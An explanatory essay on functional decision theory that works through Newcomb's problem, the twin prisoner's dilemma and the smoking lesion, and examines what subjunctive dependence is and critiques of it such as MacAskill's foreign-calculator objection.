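# Subjunctive dependence in functional decision theory, and why it is hard to imagine it absent

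## What are Newcomb's problem and the three decision theories that disagree about it?

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* as an alternative to the two standard theories, causal and evidential decision theory. On their view, an agent decides by computing a mathematical function, the decision function, that maps her beliefs, goals and observations to an action. She should ask which output of that function would be best, and act accordingly. Other systems, such as a psychological twin or someone who has studied her closely enough to predict her, may compute the same function or contain an accurate model of it. The behaviour of all these systems depends on the function's output, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence. The idea grew out of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that philosophers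 have argued over since 1969.

An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes (two-boxing) or only box B (one-boxing). Some time ago, a predictor guessed which the agent would do. She put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected one-boxing and left it empty if she expected two-boxing. She has since gone away, and nobody will change what is in the boxes. She has been right 99% of the time in similar cases. The agent knows all of this.

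| | Predictor expected one-boxing, so box B is full | Predictor expected two-boxing, so box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The $0 and the $1,001,000 come about only when the predictor has made a mistake, which happens about once in a hundred games.

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in each column of the table, so decision theorists say that it dominates one-boxing. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) strengthens the point by supposing that box B has no back and that a friend of yours is standing behind it. She can't signal to you, but she can already see whether the million is there, and it is hard to see how your choice now could make any difference to what she sees. Yet people who take one box nearly always go home with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always go home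 with $1,000.

Robert Nozick, the philosopher who first published the problem, noticed that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but that people split about evenly on what it is, "with large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly". William Newcomb, the physicist who invented the problem, favored taking one box. Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with him, recalls his reason: "why fight a God-like being?" In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39.0% of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

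### Three readings of "if I did a"

The theories have more in common than their quarrel suggests. All three rank actions by expected utility, and all three can use the same formula for it:

EU(a) = the sum, over all possible outcomes o, of P(o, if I did a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, U(o) is how much the agent values the outcome o, and P(o, if I did a) is how probable that outcome would be if she did a. She calculates the sum for each available action and takes the action with the highest sum. Yudkowsky and Soares let dollars stand for utility, so the prizes in the table can be used directly in the formula.

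The words "if I did a" can't be dropped. Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of a student wondering whether to study for an exam. The student reasons that he will either pass or fail, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat the chance of passing as the same whether or not he studies. Everyone in the dispute agrees that this is a mistake, but they disagree about Newcomb's problem because they mean different things by "if I did a".

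An evidential decision theorist uses the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a), the probability of o given the news that she does a. It equals the probability that o and a are both true, divided by the probability of a. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. In Newcomb's problem, the news that one has taken only box B makes it 99% likely that the box is full, and the news that one has taken both boxes makes it 99% likely that box B is empty. An evidential agent therefore takes one box, which by this calculation is worth $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both.

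However, the action that would be the best news can differ from the one with the best effects, and in some cases choosing by the news looks foolish. Yudkowsky describes a gene that gives people fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew die and 99% of those who don't; among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing is safer for everybody, but learning that you had decided to chew would be alarming, because it suggests that you carry the gene. An agent who chooses the most welcome news will not chew, and will be slightly more likely to die as a result. Some evidential theorists use an argument called the tickle defence to show that their agent would chew after all, but even its supporters believe that the same argument would have her take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

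Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. In a 1972 letter that gave an early statement of this view, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested that an agent should ask how probable it is that, if she took one box, the predictor would have expected one-boxing. Her act comes after the prediction and doesn't cause it, so this is just the probability that the predictor expected one-boxing, and it is the same if she takes both boxes. Whatever that probability is, taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher, so a causal agent takes both. She also chews the gum, because chewing can't change her genes.

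A predictor who knows that she reasons in this way will leave box B empty, and causal decision theorists accept that their agent will usually go home with $1,000. They say this happens because the game rewards irrational people, not because her reasoning is faulty. Weirich's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the same view even when the predictor is certain to be right, holding that a one-boxer who leaves with $1 million would still have done better by taking both boxes. A causal theorist can also grant that it would be wise to turn oneself into a one-boxer before the predictor makes the prediction, while maintaining that taking only one box when the time comes forgoes $1,000.

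The functional decision theorist disputes the claim that the one-boxer would have done better by taking both boxes. She reads "if I did a" as "if this very decision process came to the conclusion a", and FDT is the view that an agent should choose the best output of the function her decision process computes. The predictor is reliable because she has an accurate model of that function. If the function had favoured two boxes, the predictor's model would very probably have done the same, and box B would have been empty. The agent therefore compares a 99% chance of a full box with a 99% chance of an empty one, and takes one box. In the gum case, she agrees with the causal agent and chews. A gene doesn't model anybody's decisions, so she sees no reason to think she would have had a different gene if she had decided differently.

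Yudkowsky and Soares admit that one can always devise a game that rewards a bad decision rule. For example, a predictor might pay only people who always choose the action that comes first alphabetically. But Newcomb's predictor fills the box for anybody she expects to take it alone, whatever their reasoning. That seems a fair answer to the charge that the game is rigged to reward irrationality. It doesn't answer the dominance argument, though, because a causal theorist can agree that the game is fair and still insist that the money is either already in the box or not.

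### Where functional decision theory came from

Newcomb worked at the Livermore laboratory in California, and Nozick's 1969 essay introduced his puzzle to philosophers. Nozick favored taking both boxes, with some unease. Martin Gardner then wrote about the puzzle in *Scientific American* and, Benford reports, got more mail than for any other column. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper took up Stalnaker's proposal and distinguished causal from evidential theories in the way philosophers still do.

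Functional decision theory grew out of separate work, much of it on the discussion site LessWrong. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) asked readers to imagine being a program that can read its own source code, and to consider what follows if that program returns one output rather than another on a given input. Any other program that runs it as a part will receive that output, and a separately written program that is logically equivalent to it will return the same output. Dai's proposal became known as updateless decision theory. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a version in which the agent looks for the best policy, meaning a plan of which action to take after each possible observation. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, published the following year, started from the diagrams that causal theorists use to show what causes what. He added the abstract outputs of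 computations to these diagrams and treated the agent's decision as one such output.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's, and credits several academic philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and David Gauthier, with related ideas. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI, supported both that conference paper and the long exposition by Yudkowsky and Soares from the same year. A revised version of the conference paper (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* under the same title.

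### What an agent imagines when she weighs an option

Yudkowsky and Soares describe choosing as a procedure. The agent has a model of the world, which may be anything from a loose set of beliefs to a full probability distribution. For each possible action, she makes an altered version of the model, called a hypothetical, that shows how things would be if she took that action. She calculates the expected utility of each hypothetical and takes the action with the highest. The three theories differ in how they construct the hypotheticals. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent gives box B the same chance of being full in both hypotheticals, while a functional agent treats it as probably full if she takes only box B and probably empty if she takes both boxes.

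A hypothetical is a tool for choosing, not a belief about what will happen. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to notes on scratch paper, because the agent makes it out of her beliefs, uses it once and can throw it away. An agent who follows functional decision theory and knows herself well is almost sure that she will take one box, and so she is almost sure that box B is full. She will also say that box B would probably be empty if she took both. She isn't contradicting herself, because she expects to find the box full and imagines it empty only to rule out taking both.

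Pictures of this kind depart from the facts, and they can do so in two quite different ways. Suppose that an agent sees a $1 bill and a $100 bill, may take only one of them, and takes the $100. If she had taken the $1, she would have been $99 poorer. That is an ordinary counterfactual. Its "if" part is false, but it could have been true, since nothing in logic or arithmetic stood between her and the smaller bill. (The example also shows why causal and functional theorists both reject the evidential reading. On hearing that a sensible person had taken the $1, one would guess that she had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000.)

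The sum of 6288 and 1048 is 7336, and it could not be anything else. A conditional that begins "if 6288 + 1048 were 3159" therefore supposes something impossible, which makes it a counterpossible. Functional agents need counterpossibles because a function's output on a given input is logically necessary. If an agent's decision function in fact returns one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, then "if my decision function returned two-boxing here" also supposes something impossible. She doesn't know this while she is still deliberating. But she has at least two options to compare and her function will return only one of them, so she always has to imagine at least one impossibility. A causal agent avoids this because she asks only what would follow if her body moved differently.

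The best-known accounts of "if" are little help here. Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that "if P had been true, Q would have been true" is true when Q holds in the nearest possible world where P does. On the usual reading, it is also true when there is no possible world where P holds. It would then be true both that box B would have been empty if the agent's function had returned two-boxing and that it would have been full, so the agent couldn't use these conditionals to rank her options. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, although they regard the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. Soares and Levinstein likewise leave the matter to future work because they consider the cases they discuss clear enough without it.

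## What is subjunctive dependence, and how does it differ from causation and correlation?

Even without a full account of counterpossibles, a functional agent must decide what else should change when she imagines her decision function giving a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that everything that subjunctively depends on the output should change and everything else should stay the same. They define the behaviour of two physical systems as subjunctively dependent on a function when both systems compute it.

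Each system depends on the function, and neither has to influence the other or be near it. In Newcomb's problem, the two systems are the agent and the predictor's model of her, which may be a mental picture, a page of notes or a computer simulation. Her choice and the prediction both depend on what her decision function returns, given what she believes and wants as she stands in front of the boxes. Strictly speaking, the prediction doesn't depend on her choice. Their order doesn't matter, and Soares and Levinstein point out that the predictor could have made the prediction before the agent was born.

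In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares disclaim any commitment to abstract objects that control physical ones. They say they mention the function only to simplify the exposition, and could instead have written that the agent and the predictor depend on each other. They take no view on what computations or logical objects are.

### Calculators, a scribe and a coincidence of colour

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both working out 6288 + 1048. Their circuits may be quite different. If you see one display 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other will too, although no signal passes between them. You can't be certain, because you may have misread the first display, or a cosmic ray may have struck the second machine. But if nothing has gone wrong, the answers must be the same as a matter of logic.

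If a scribe in Paris copies the number on a calculator's display, what she writes depends causally on the calculator. Yudkowsky and Soares say it also depends subjunctively, because if the display had been different, she would have written something different. They therefore treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, likewise allows for both causal and non-causal links. Two people's decisions may involve the same calculation because one did the sum and told the other the answer, or because one predicted the other.

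The scribe doesn't add anything up, so she doesn't quite fit a definition that requires two systems to compute the same function. Here the term has a wider sense, in which one thing depends on another if it would have been different had the other been different. FDT needs the wider sense because the money in box B doesn't compute anything either. The predictor put it there because her model of the agent took one box. The link between the agent's decision function and the model is logical, while the links from the model to the money are causal. An FDT agent has to follow the whole chain to work out what a different decision would be worth.

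Correlation alone does not establish subjunctive dependence. Suppose the calculator in Paris is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so their colours are not subjunctively dependent.

Soares and Levinstein describe a predictor that guesses from eye colour alone, in a population where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed functional agent who knows this will take both boxes, because her decision function has no bearing on the guess. Yet this predictor is right about blue-eyed people as often as Newcomb's predictor is right about everyone. By contrast, they accept that a prediction can depend on the agent's decision function even if the predictor knows nothing about how she thinks and only looks up her movements in a reliable appointment book. If the entry for tomorrow is "Damascus", that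 is because her decision function returns staying in Damascus. The difference must be that the entry would have changed if she had been going to decide differently, whereas her eye colour would not. Soares and Levinstein admit that they still need a general theory of which predictions depend on the agent's decision function.

The LessWrong post *dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* proposes that a prediction subjunctively depends on an agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that would survive a change in the agent's source code. The eye-colour predictor fails this test because a blue-eyed agent with different code might take one box, and the predictor's guess would stay the same. One reader liked the test but objected that FDT should also apply to humans, who don't control their source code. The test also covers only predictions, whereas two calculators can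 depend on the same sum without either predicting anything.

### Dependence without a common cause

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that two calculators can agree without having a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth owe their existence to many of the same historical events, which might explain their agreement, so they consider one found on the far side of the universe. If it did the same sum as ours and got the same answer, we might conclude that humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently. Two species could also arrive independently at the same theory of rational choice. Something would explain the agreement, perhaps a law of nature or a mathematical structure, but it needn't be a cause.

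*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a discussion of the ideas behind Yudkowsky's earlier theory, gives a more technical argument. When two things are correlated only because of a common cause, the correlation disappears once you fully know that cause. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm because low air pressure produces both, but once you know the pressure, the barometer doesn't help you predict the weather any better. Now suppose you know the complete initial state of both calculators but haven't worked out the sum. You can still predict one display from the other. Their shared past can't account for this correlation, because its effects are already part of the state you know. Since you don't yet know the result of the calculation, the proposal is to treat that result as a further factor on which both displays depend.

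This seems right about how someone who can't do the sum should arrange her beliefs. But someone who could instantly work out what follows from the initial state would already know both displays, so she would learn nothing from looking at either. The argument therefore doesn't show that sums are an extra kind of cause, and it fits well with Yudkowsky and Soares's neutrality about what functions are.

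Chris_Leong goes further and argues that these links have more to do with what an agent knows than with the world itself. Suppose two people must each choose A or B. A predictor knows that each will choose A whether he tells her that the other person will choose A or that the other person will choose the same as she does. Someone told the first fact will regard the other person's choice as settled, while someone told the second will regard it as varying with her own. If he tells each person a different fact, only the one told the second will think their choices are linked. This is hard to reconcile with the original definition, on which two systems either compute the same function or don't. But any agent has to decide using the dependencies she believes in, and these may differ from one person to the next.

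### The twin and the lesion

In the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her twin must each cooperate or defect, and they cannot communicate. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each. If both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The prizes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with a cooperating twin in place of a full box. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

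A causal agent defects, because her choice can't affect her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. A functional agent treats her reasoning as a process that is also going on in the other room. It will reach the same conclusion in both places, so she compares $1,000,000 if both cooperate with $1,000 if both defect, and cooperates. An evidential agent also cooperates, because learning that she had cooperated would be good news.

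As with the gum, the evidential and functional agents choose differently in the smoking lesion, a problem that the philosopher Brian Skyrms published in 1980. In the problem, smoking is harmless, but some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

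Gibbard and Harper noticed that Newcomb's problem becomes the smoking lesion problem if you change the labels. Smoking replaces two-boxing, the lesion replaces a disposition to two-box, and death replaces an empty box. An evidential agent refrains from smoking for the same reason she takes one box, and a causal agent smokes for the same reason she takes both. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a rational agent can't consistently take one box and smoke.

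A functional agent does both. The predictor's guess comes from a model of her decision function, so the guess and her action are like the displays of two calculators doing the same sum. The lesion, like the gene in the gum case, contains no model of her. So when she imagines deciding differently, she leaves the probability of cancer unchanged, and she smokes.

A causal theorist may object that the two cases are alike in the way that matters, because in both the agent can no longer affect the million by the time she acts. Yudkowsky and Soares respond with an argument of Yudkowsky's. Suppose that before the predictor makes her guess, a causal agent can bind herself to take a single box, and that before the cancer spreads, she can bind herself not to smoke. She will eagerly accept the first commitment, because it makes a full box much more likely, and decline the second, because it does nothing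 for her health. So even a causal agent recognises a difference between the cases, though she can still say that it stops mattering once the predictor has gone.

A lesion that makes people love smoking presumably affects what they decide, but it can't change the output of the decision function, as Soares and Levinstein explain in discussing a similar case. Given an agent's beliefs, goals and observations, the function has a fixed output, and a lesion can no more alter it than a blow to the head can alter the sum of 6288 and 1048. A lesion can, however, change the goals that go into the function, or stop the agent from acting on its output. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that it changes the goals. In their version, people with the lesion value smoking at $1,000, people without it dislike smoking slightly, and the agent doesn't know which group she belongs to. Her decision to smoke only takes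 effect if she has the lesion, so it is worth $1,000 multiplied by the probability that she has it. Her risk of cancer is the same whichever way she decides.

They call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. The problem requires an agent who doesn't know what she wants, and it is unfair to evidential theorists because nobody in a population of evidential agents would smoke, so smoking could not be a sign of the lesion. The case still illustrates the difference between a predictor and a mere correlate, but it is weak evidence against evidential decision theory.

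### Changing the token and changing the type

The sentence "the cat sat on the mat" contains two tokens of a single type, the word "the". Yudkowsky and Soares borrow this distinction from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and say that a causal agent imagines changing a token, while a functional agent imagines changing the type. In the twin's dilemma, the token is the agent's action in her own room. A causal agent imagines that action changing while the other room stays the same, just as you can cross out one "the" and leave the other. The type is the decision function's answer to the problem. Each twin's action is a token of that answer, so a functional agent who imagines a different answer imagines it in both rooms. She is still choosing an action, and Soares and Levinstein make clear that FDT doesn't ask her to choose which algorithm to have.

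Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that nobody can control a mathematical function by arguing that a causal agent in a deterministic world has the same problem. She compares several actions, although she can really take only one. They argue that any principled reason for denying that a functional agent controls the type would also show that a causal agent doesn't control the token. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks control requires more than one real possibility. It is less convincing against someone who thinks control requires a physical effect, because the causal agent's action does have effects, while nothing travels from one twin's room to the other.

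In a comment on *dissolving confusion around functional decision theory*, one defender of theories like FDT distinguishes controlling the past from changing it. Suppose you will get $1,000,000 if the state of the universe one minute ago logically implied that you would raise your hand now, and $1,000 if you keep your hand still. A causal agent keeps her hand still because she can't influence the past. The commenter's agent raises her hand. She doesn't think this changes the past, which already implied that she would raise it. But the past implied this because of how she reasons about such offers, and in that sense she thinks she controls that fact about the past.

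### When the match is imperfect

Real predictors make mistakes, and an agent may act partly at random. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that this weakens the dependence without removing it, just as a calculator that sometimes errs is still a guide to the right answer. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes three slightly unreliable calculators working on the same problem. If two show 56,088 and the third shows 56,086, most of us would conclude that the answer is probably 56,088. We treat each display as fallible evidence of a single result, and therefore of what the other calculators will show.

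We can calculate the effect of a weaker dependence in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor has a model of the agent's decision function and is right with probability q, whatever the agent does. Then box B is full with probability q if the function returns one-boxing and with probability 1 − q if it returns two-boxing. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The first is larger whenever q is above 0.5005. A functional agent would therefore take one box even if the predictor were right only 51% of the time, because her decision would still shift the chance of a full box by two percentage points, which is worth $20,000. She would take both boxes if the predictor were right only half the time.

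Randomness in an agent's choice matters only if the predictor can't foresee it. Soares and Levinstein discuss a case by the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which Death tells an agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted whether she will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and she will die if she is in the city he picked. She values her life at $1,000. For $1 she can buy a truly random coin to choose the city for her. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. A functional agent expects Death to be waiting in any city she picks herself, so going without the coin is worth nothing to her, while buying it gives her an even chance of survival and is worth $499. On two leading versions of CDT, the agent turns the coin down because she treats Death's location as independent of her choice and so always values at least one of the cities at $500 or more. (Soares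 and Levinstein allow that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin.) A coin that only looked random to the agent would not help her, because Death could predict how it would land.

The predictor's model may also only approximate the agent. Soares and Levinstein think that a decent approximation's output should still vary with the agent's own output in the hypotheticals she considers, but they have no full theory of how similar the two functions must be.

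## What must two systems share for their behaviour to depend on the same function?

In the twin's dilemma, Soares and Levinstein reason that the agent controls her own algorithm's output, and therefore her twin's, because the two algorithms are the same. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of subjunctive dependence requires only that the two systems compute the same function. An algorithm is a particular series of steps, while a function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. Counting sort and Quicksort, for example, sort a list by different steps but reach the same result, so they are different algorithms for one function. Two calculators with different circuits can therefore satisfy the definition, and a predictor's model needn't resemble a brain.

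### The function, the input and the machinery

Whether two systems compute the same function can depend on how finely you describe their outputs. Suppose one calculator shows 6288 + 1048 as 7336 and another, which rounds to the nearest ten, shows 7340. They compute the same function if you only want the sum to the nearest ten, but different functions if you care about every digit. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model can be wrong about which hand the agent will use, as long as it is right about how many boxes she will take. But if the second calculator multiplies instead, no useful level of detail will make the two functions the same. It will show 6,589,824, and someone who imagines the sum coming out differently has no obvious reason to imagine the product changing with it.

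The two systems must also be working on the same input, or on inputs that the function treats alike. If someone in Tokyo types 6288 + 1049, her calculator performs addition like the one in Paris, but on different numbers. This matters when an agent can tell whether she is real or a simulation in the predictor's computer. Her best plan is to take one box if she is simulated and both if she is real. The predictor fills box B because the simulation takes one box, and the real agent leaves with $1,001,000. She and the simulation compute the same function on different inputs, so her choice need not match the prediction.

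It isn't always clear what counts as a difference in input. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) claims to know that he isn't the predictor's simulation of him, because he is conscious and we can stipulate that the simulation isn't. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that if he can notice this difference and act on it, the simulation will be a poor predictor of what he does. That seems right, because his being conscious weakens the dependence only if it affects what he decides, and in that case the predictor has left something out of her model.

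Finally, the function has to be carried out by a physical process that would have given a different answer if the function had. A photograph of a calculator displaying 7336 shows the right answer to our sum, but it would show 7336 whatever the sum was. Real machines meet this condition imperfectly. A calculator with an eight-digit display adds correctly only until the answer needs nine digits, and two computers running identical code can give different outputs because of timing or a hardware fault. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, the agent's arm may jerk towards the second box after she has decided to leave it, or the predictor's simulation may crash, so that the predictor has to guess.

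### Does the function determine what a brain does?

One LessWrong commenter thinks it is backwards to say that a brain's behaviour depends on a function. A brain is a physical process, and we say which function it computes by considering what it would have done with various inputs. The function summarises those facts, so it can't make them true. A defender of FDT replied that a person's brain implements a decision procedure that determines what her body does, as when she decides to lift her left hand and it goes up. The commenter accepted that the brain determines what the body does, but not that a mathematical function determines what the brain does.

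The commenter allowed that in some cases the function does seem to come first. If you ask a programmer for code that squares numbers, the squaring function helps to explain what her program displays, because she had it in mind when she wrote the code. But human brains evolved, without anyone picking out a function and implementing it.

If two brains fit the same description for every relevant input, you can still learn about one from the other, whatever made them alike. Yudkowsky and Soares have also denied being committed to functions that physically act on matter. But the complaint removes an easy explanation of why the agent should treat her twin's behaviour as up to her. If the function is only a description that happens to fit both brains, a causal theorist can say that the agent should imagine her own brain changing so that the description no longer fits it. The definition of subjunctive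 dependence doesn't show that this is wrong.

### The foreign calculator

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which systems share an algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it puts a minus sign in front of a number wherever we would expect none, and omits it wherever we would expect one. Given 2 + 2, the foreign calculator displays −4. If the minus sign means the same there as it does here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so the two machines run different algorithms. If people in that country write positive numbers with a minus sign, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is nothing to find out beyond the two physical processes, and that which algorithm each machine runs depends on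 how we choose to read its symbols.

He then applies this to a predictor who simulates the agent. Under FDT, she should take one box if the simulation runs her algorithm and both if it doesn't, but whether it does depends on how its symbols are interpreted. If the choice of interpretation is arbitrary, FDT doesn't determine what she should do.

Philosophers have proposed accounts of when a physical process performs a given computation, but MacAskill expects these accounts to create the opposite problem. Most rely on a mapping from physical states to computational states. There are usually many such mappings, so a single process will count as running many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might match the agent's decision algorithm, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her decision, although it has nothing to do with the boxes.

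A commenter on MacAskill's post replied that the calculators are plainly isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the outputs turns one into the other. Suppose the agent's simulation thinks in French, so that it concludes "deux boîtes" when she concludes "two-box". She can still compare the pair "one-box" and "une boîte" with the pair "two-box" and "deux boîtes", and the first pair is better. She and the simulation differ in weight, speed and power consumption too, but nothing in Newcomb's problem depends on those.

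A LessWrong defender of FDT argues instead that the two machines do compute different functions, because how people read a calculator's display can't change what the calculator does. One machine pairs 2 + 2 with 4 and the other pairs it with −4. But the foreign machine has to work out the ordinary answer before it can reverse the sign, so it uses the ordinary function as a part, or subfunction, of its own, and both displays depend on that part. The same would hold for a machine that always displayed the right answer plus one.

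Another reader asked why one shouldn't say instead that the ordinary calculator first works out −4 and then drops the sign. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, since each function is the other with its sign reversed. To choose between them, one would have to open the machines and see whether either contains a circuit for adding followed by one for reversing signs. The defence also relies on reading "2", "+" and "4" in the usual way from the start, which is the step MacAskill questions. But the agent doesn't need to know which function is part of which, because the displays vary together either way.

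### What one output lets you work out about another

A reader of the LessWrong copy of Bentham's Bulldog's post proposes that two systems run the same algorithm when knowing the output of one helps you work out the output of the other. This test fails for two calculators adding 2 + 2, because you can do the sum in your head without looking at either display. It only works for computations hard enough that knowing one output saves you effort. The test does work for an agent's own decision while she is deliberating, because she doesn't yet know what she will decide.

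In one example, two agents differ in both their labels and their inputs. An agent sits in a red room and her twin sits in a blue one. She is a program written in the computer language C, and he is written in c, an invented language that is C with capital and small letters swapped. She supposes that FDT cooperates in her situation. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the steps that lead FDT to cooperate still gives a legitimate computation, so FDT would also cooperate in a blue room when facing a twin in a red one. Translating a program from C into c never changes its behaviour, so her twin cooperates too. By the same reasoning, if she defects, he defects. She prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so she cooperates.

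This is a better answer to MacAskill than relabelling alone. The agent proves what her twin does rather than inferring it from a statistical association, and she has nothing similar to prove about a gene that is correlated with two-boxing. The foreign calculator is no longer a problem either, because the inference is valid however one reads the minus sign. However, the agent must know a good deal about her twin's program, and she will seldom know that much about a human predictor.

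Without any such restriction, relabelling makes matches too easy to find. Suppose the agent takes one box and the economy grows that year. One could label growth "one-box" and call it a match, but this gives no reason to think that, with the labels fixed in advance, the economy would have done something else if she had taken both boxes. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post points to an account by the philosopher David Chalmers that imposes a condition of this sort. It requires the causal relations among a system's parts to mirror the structure of the computation, including for states that never occur. The reader thinks that, on this account, the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. The account makes accidental matches much harder to find, though it doesn't by itself show that there are none.

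Abram Demski, who defends theories like FDT and commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, agrees that a successful account must not tie the agent's decision to the economy, and sees this requirement as one of the main obstacles to finding one. But he thinks other questions, such as whether an organism is suffering, also require facts about which computation is going on. He also suggests that dependence may be partly subjective, as many people already believe probabilities are, though he admits that less indeterminacy is better.

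### Near-copies

Few predictors would run an exact copy of the agent's algorithm, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks that FDT has nothing to offer when the copy is inexact. Suppose the agent's algorithm returns one-boxing. He sees no fact that could settle whether a similar algorithm would have returned two-boxing if the agent's had, partly because it is mathematically impossible for the agent's algorithm to return two-boxing.

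He argues that asking how probable it is that the other algorithm returns two-boxing, given that hers does, brings back the evidential theorist's mistakes. If the predictor relied on a gene, the agent would take one box because that would be good news about the gene. Counting only what her decision indicates about other algorithms, and ignoring genes and lesions, doesn't help. Suppose an algorithm checks whether she has the lesion and damages her health if she does. Her decision to smoke would then be bad news about an algorithm's output, so she would refrain, which is not what functional theorists want. He concludes that they need a measure of similarity between algorithms that isn't just the correlation between their outputs and that ignores irrelevant similarities, such as whether two people make the same jokes, but he can't see what it would be.

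Correlation alone is not enough. Besides how often a predictor is right, we can ask how she arrives at her guess and whether she would have guessed differently about someone who reasoned differently. Game theorists have made some progress on a formal version of the problem, in which the players are programs that can read each other's code. In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 treatment, cooperation depended on the two programs being identical. Later work describes programs that cooperate even though their code differs, so exact copying isn't always necessary. But this work doesn't show how to judge a near-copy whose code nobody has.

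Bentham's Bulldog also objects that FDT would treat a simulation and a gene test differently even if their predictions always agreed. A reader of the LessWrong copy denies this. If the simulation is wrong in exactly the cases where people act against their gene, its output depends on the gene and not on the agent's decision function, even if it is called a simulation. An agent following FDT would therefore take both boxes in either case.

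He also describes a stranger case, in which someone who has been psychologically identical to you until now faces you in a prisoner's dilemma and defects. Given that he defects, you do better to defect. But if you defect, you are both running the same algorithm, so you should cooperate. And if you cooperate, you are running different algorithms, so you should defect. This loop arises only if what each of you does this time determines whether you are running the same algorithm. If you are both deterministic and get the same input, you can't cooperate while he defects, so the loop never starts. If chance or some difference in input can make you act differently, the dependence was only partial, and its strength doesn't change as you decide.

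### Scots, Englishmen and sudden changes of advice

MacAskill lists several ways in which a predictor could do better than chance without running anything like the agent's algorithm. She might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. She might know how the agent has acted before. Or she might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that the agent will struggle to leave behind a box in their favourite colour. MacAskill thinks that most realistic predictors would be like this and that FDT would recommend two-boxing against them. But he argues that people who favour one-boxing in Newcomb's problem never seemed to care whether the predictor was running a simulation.

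Many of his readers were willing to take both boxes against the nationality predictor, just as a functional agent does against the predictor who goes by eye colour. One reader noted that an evidential agent who knows her own nationality might do the same. Demski was more sympathetic to MacAskill and thought that existing versions of FDT take both boxes too often. He suggested that nationality might not be wholly independent of the decision. Suppose a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this inclines them to take both boxes. If one of them imagines deciding differently, she should perhaps imagine the others doing so too, which would slightly change the statistics the predictor relies on.

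MacAskill's other examples are harder to classify. Knowing how someone responds to green means knowing a small part of her decision function, so even the predictor with the paintbrush may have a rough model of her. This leads to his complaint that FDT's advice changes abruptly. Suppose a physical process, such as a lesion, both inclines people to one-box and puts money in box B. FDT recommends taking both boxes. If an onlooker instead examines the lesion and fills the box when it will make the agent one-box, MacAskill presumes that FDT will recommend one-boxing, because somebody is now making a prediction. He asks why the onlooker should matter so much. If a simple process is gradually made more like a predictor, a tiny physical change will at some point reverse FDT's advice.

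The onlooker is less of a problem than he supposes. A reader who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* replied that the lesion still comes before the agent's decision and doesn't depend on it, so adding someone who merely reads the lesion changes nothing. FDT recommends two-boxing in both cases. Its recommendation depends on whether the agent's decision function affects the guess, not on whether an agent makes the guess.

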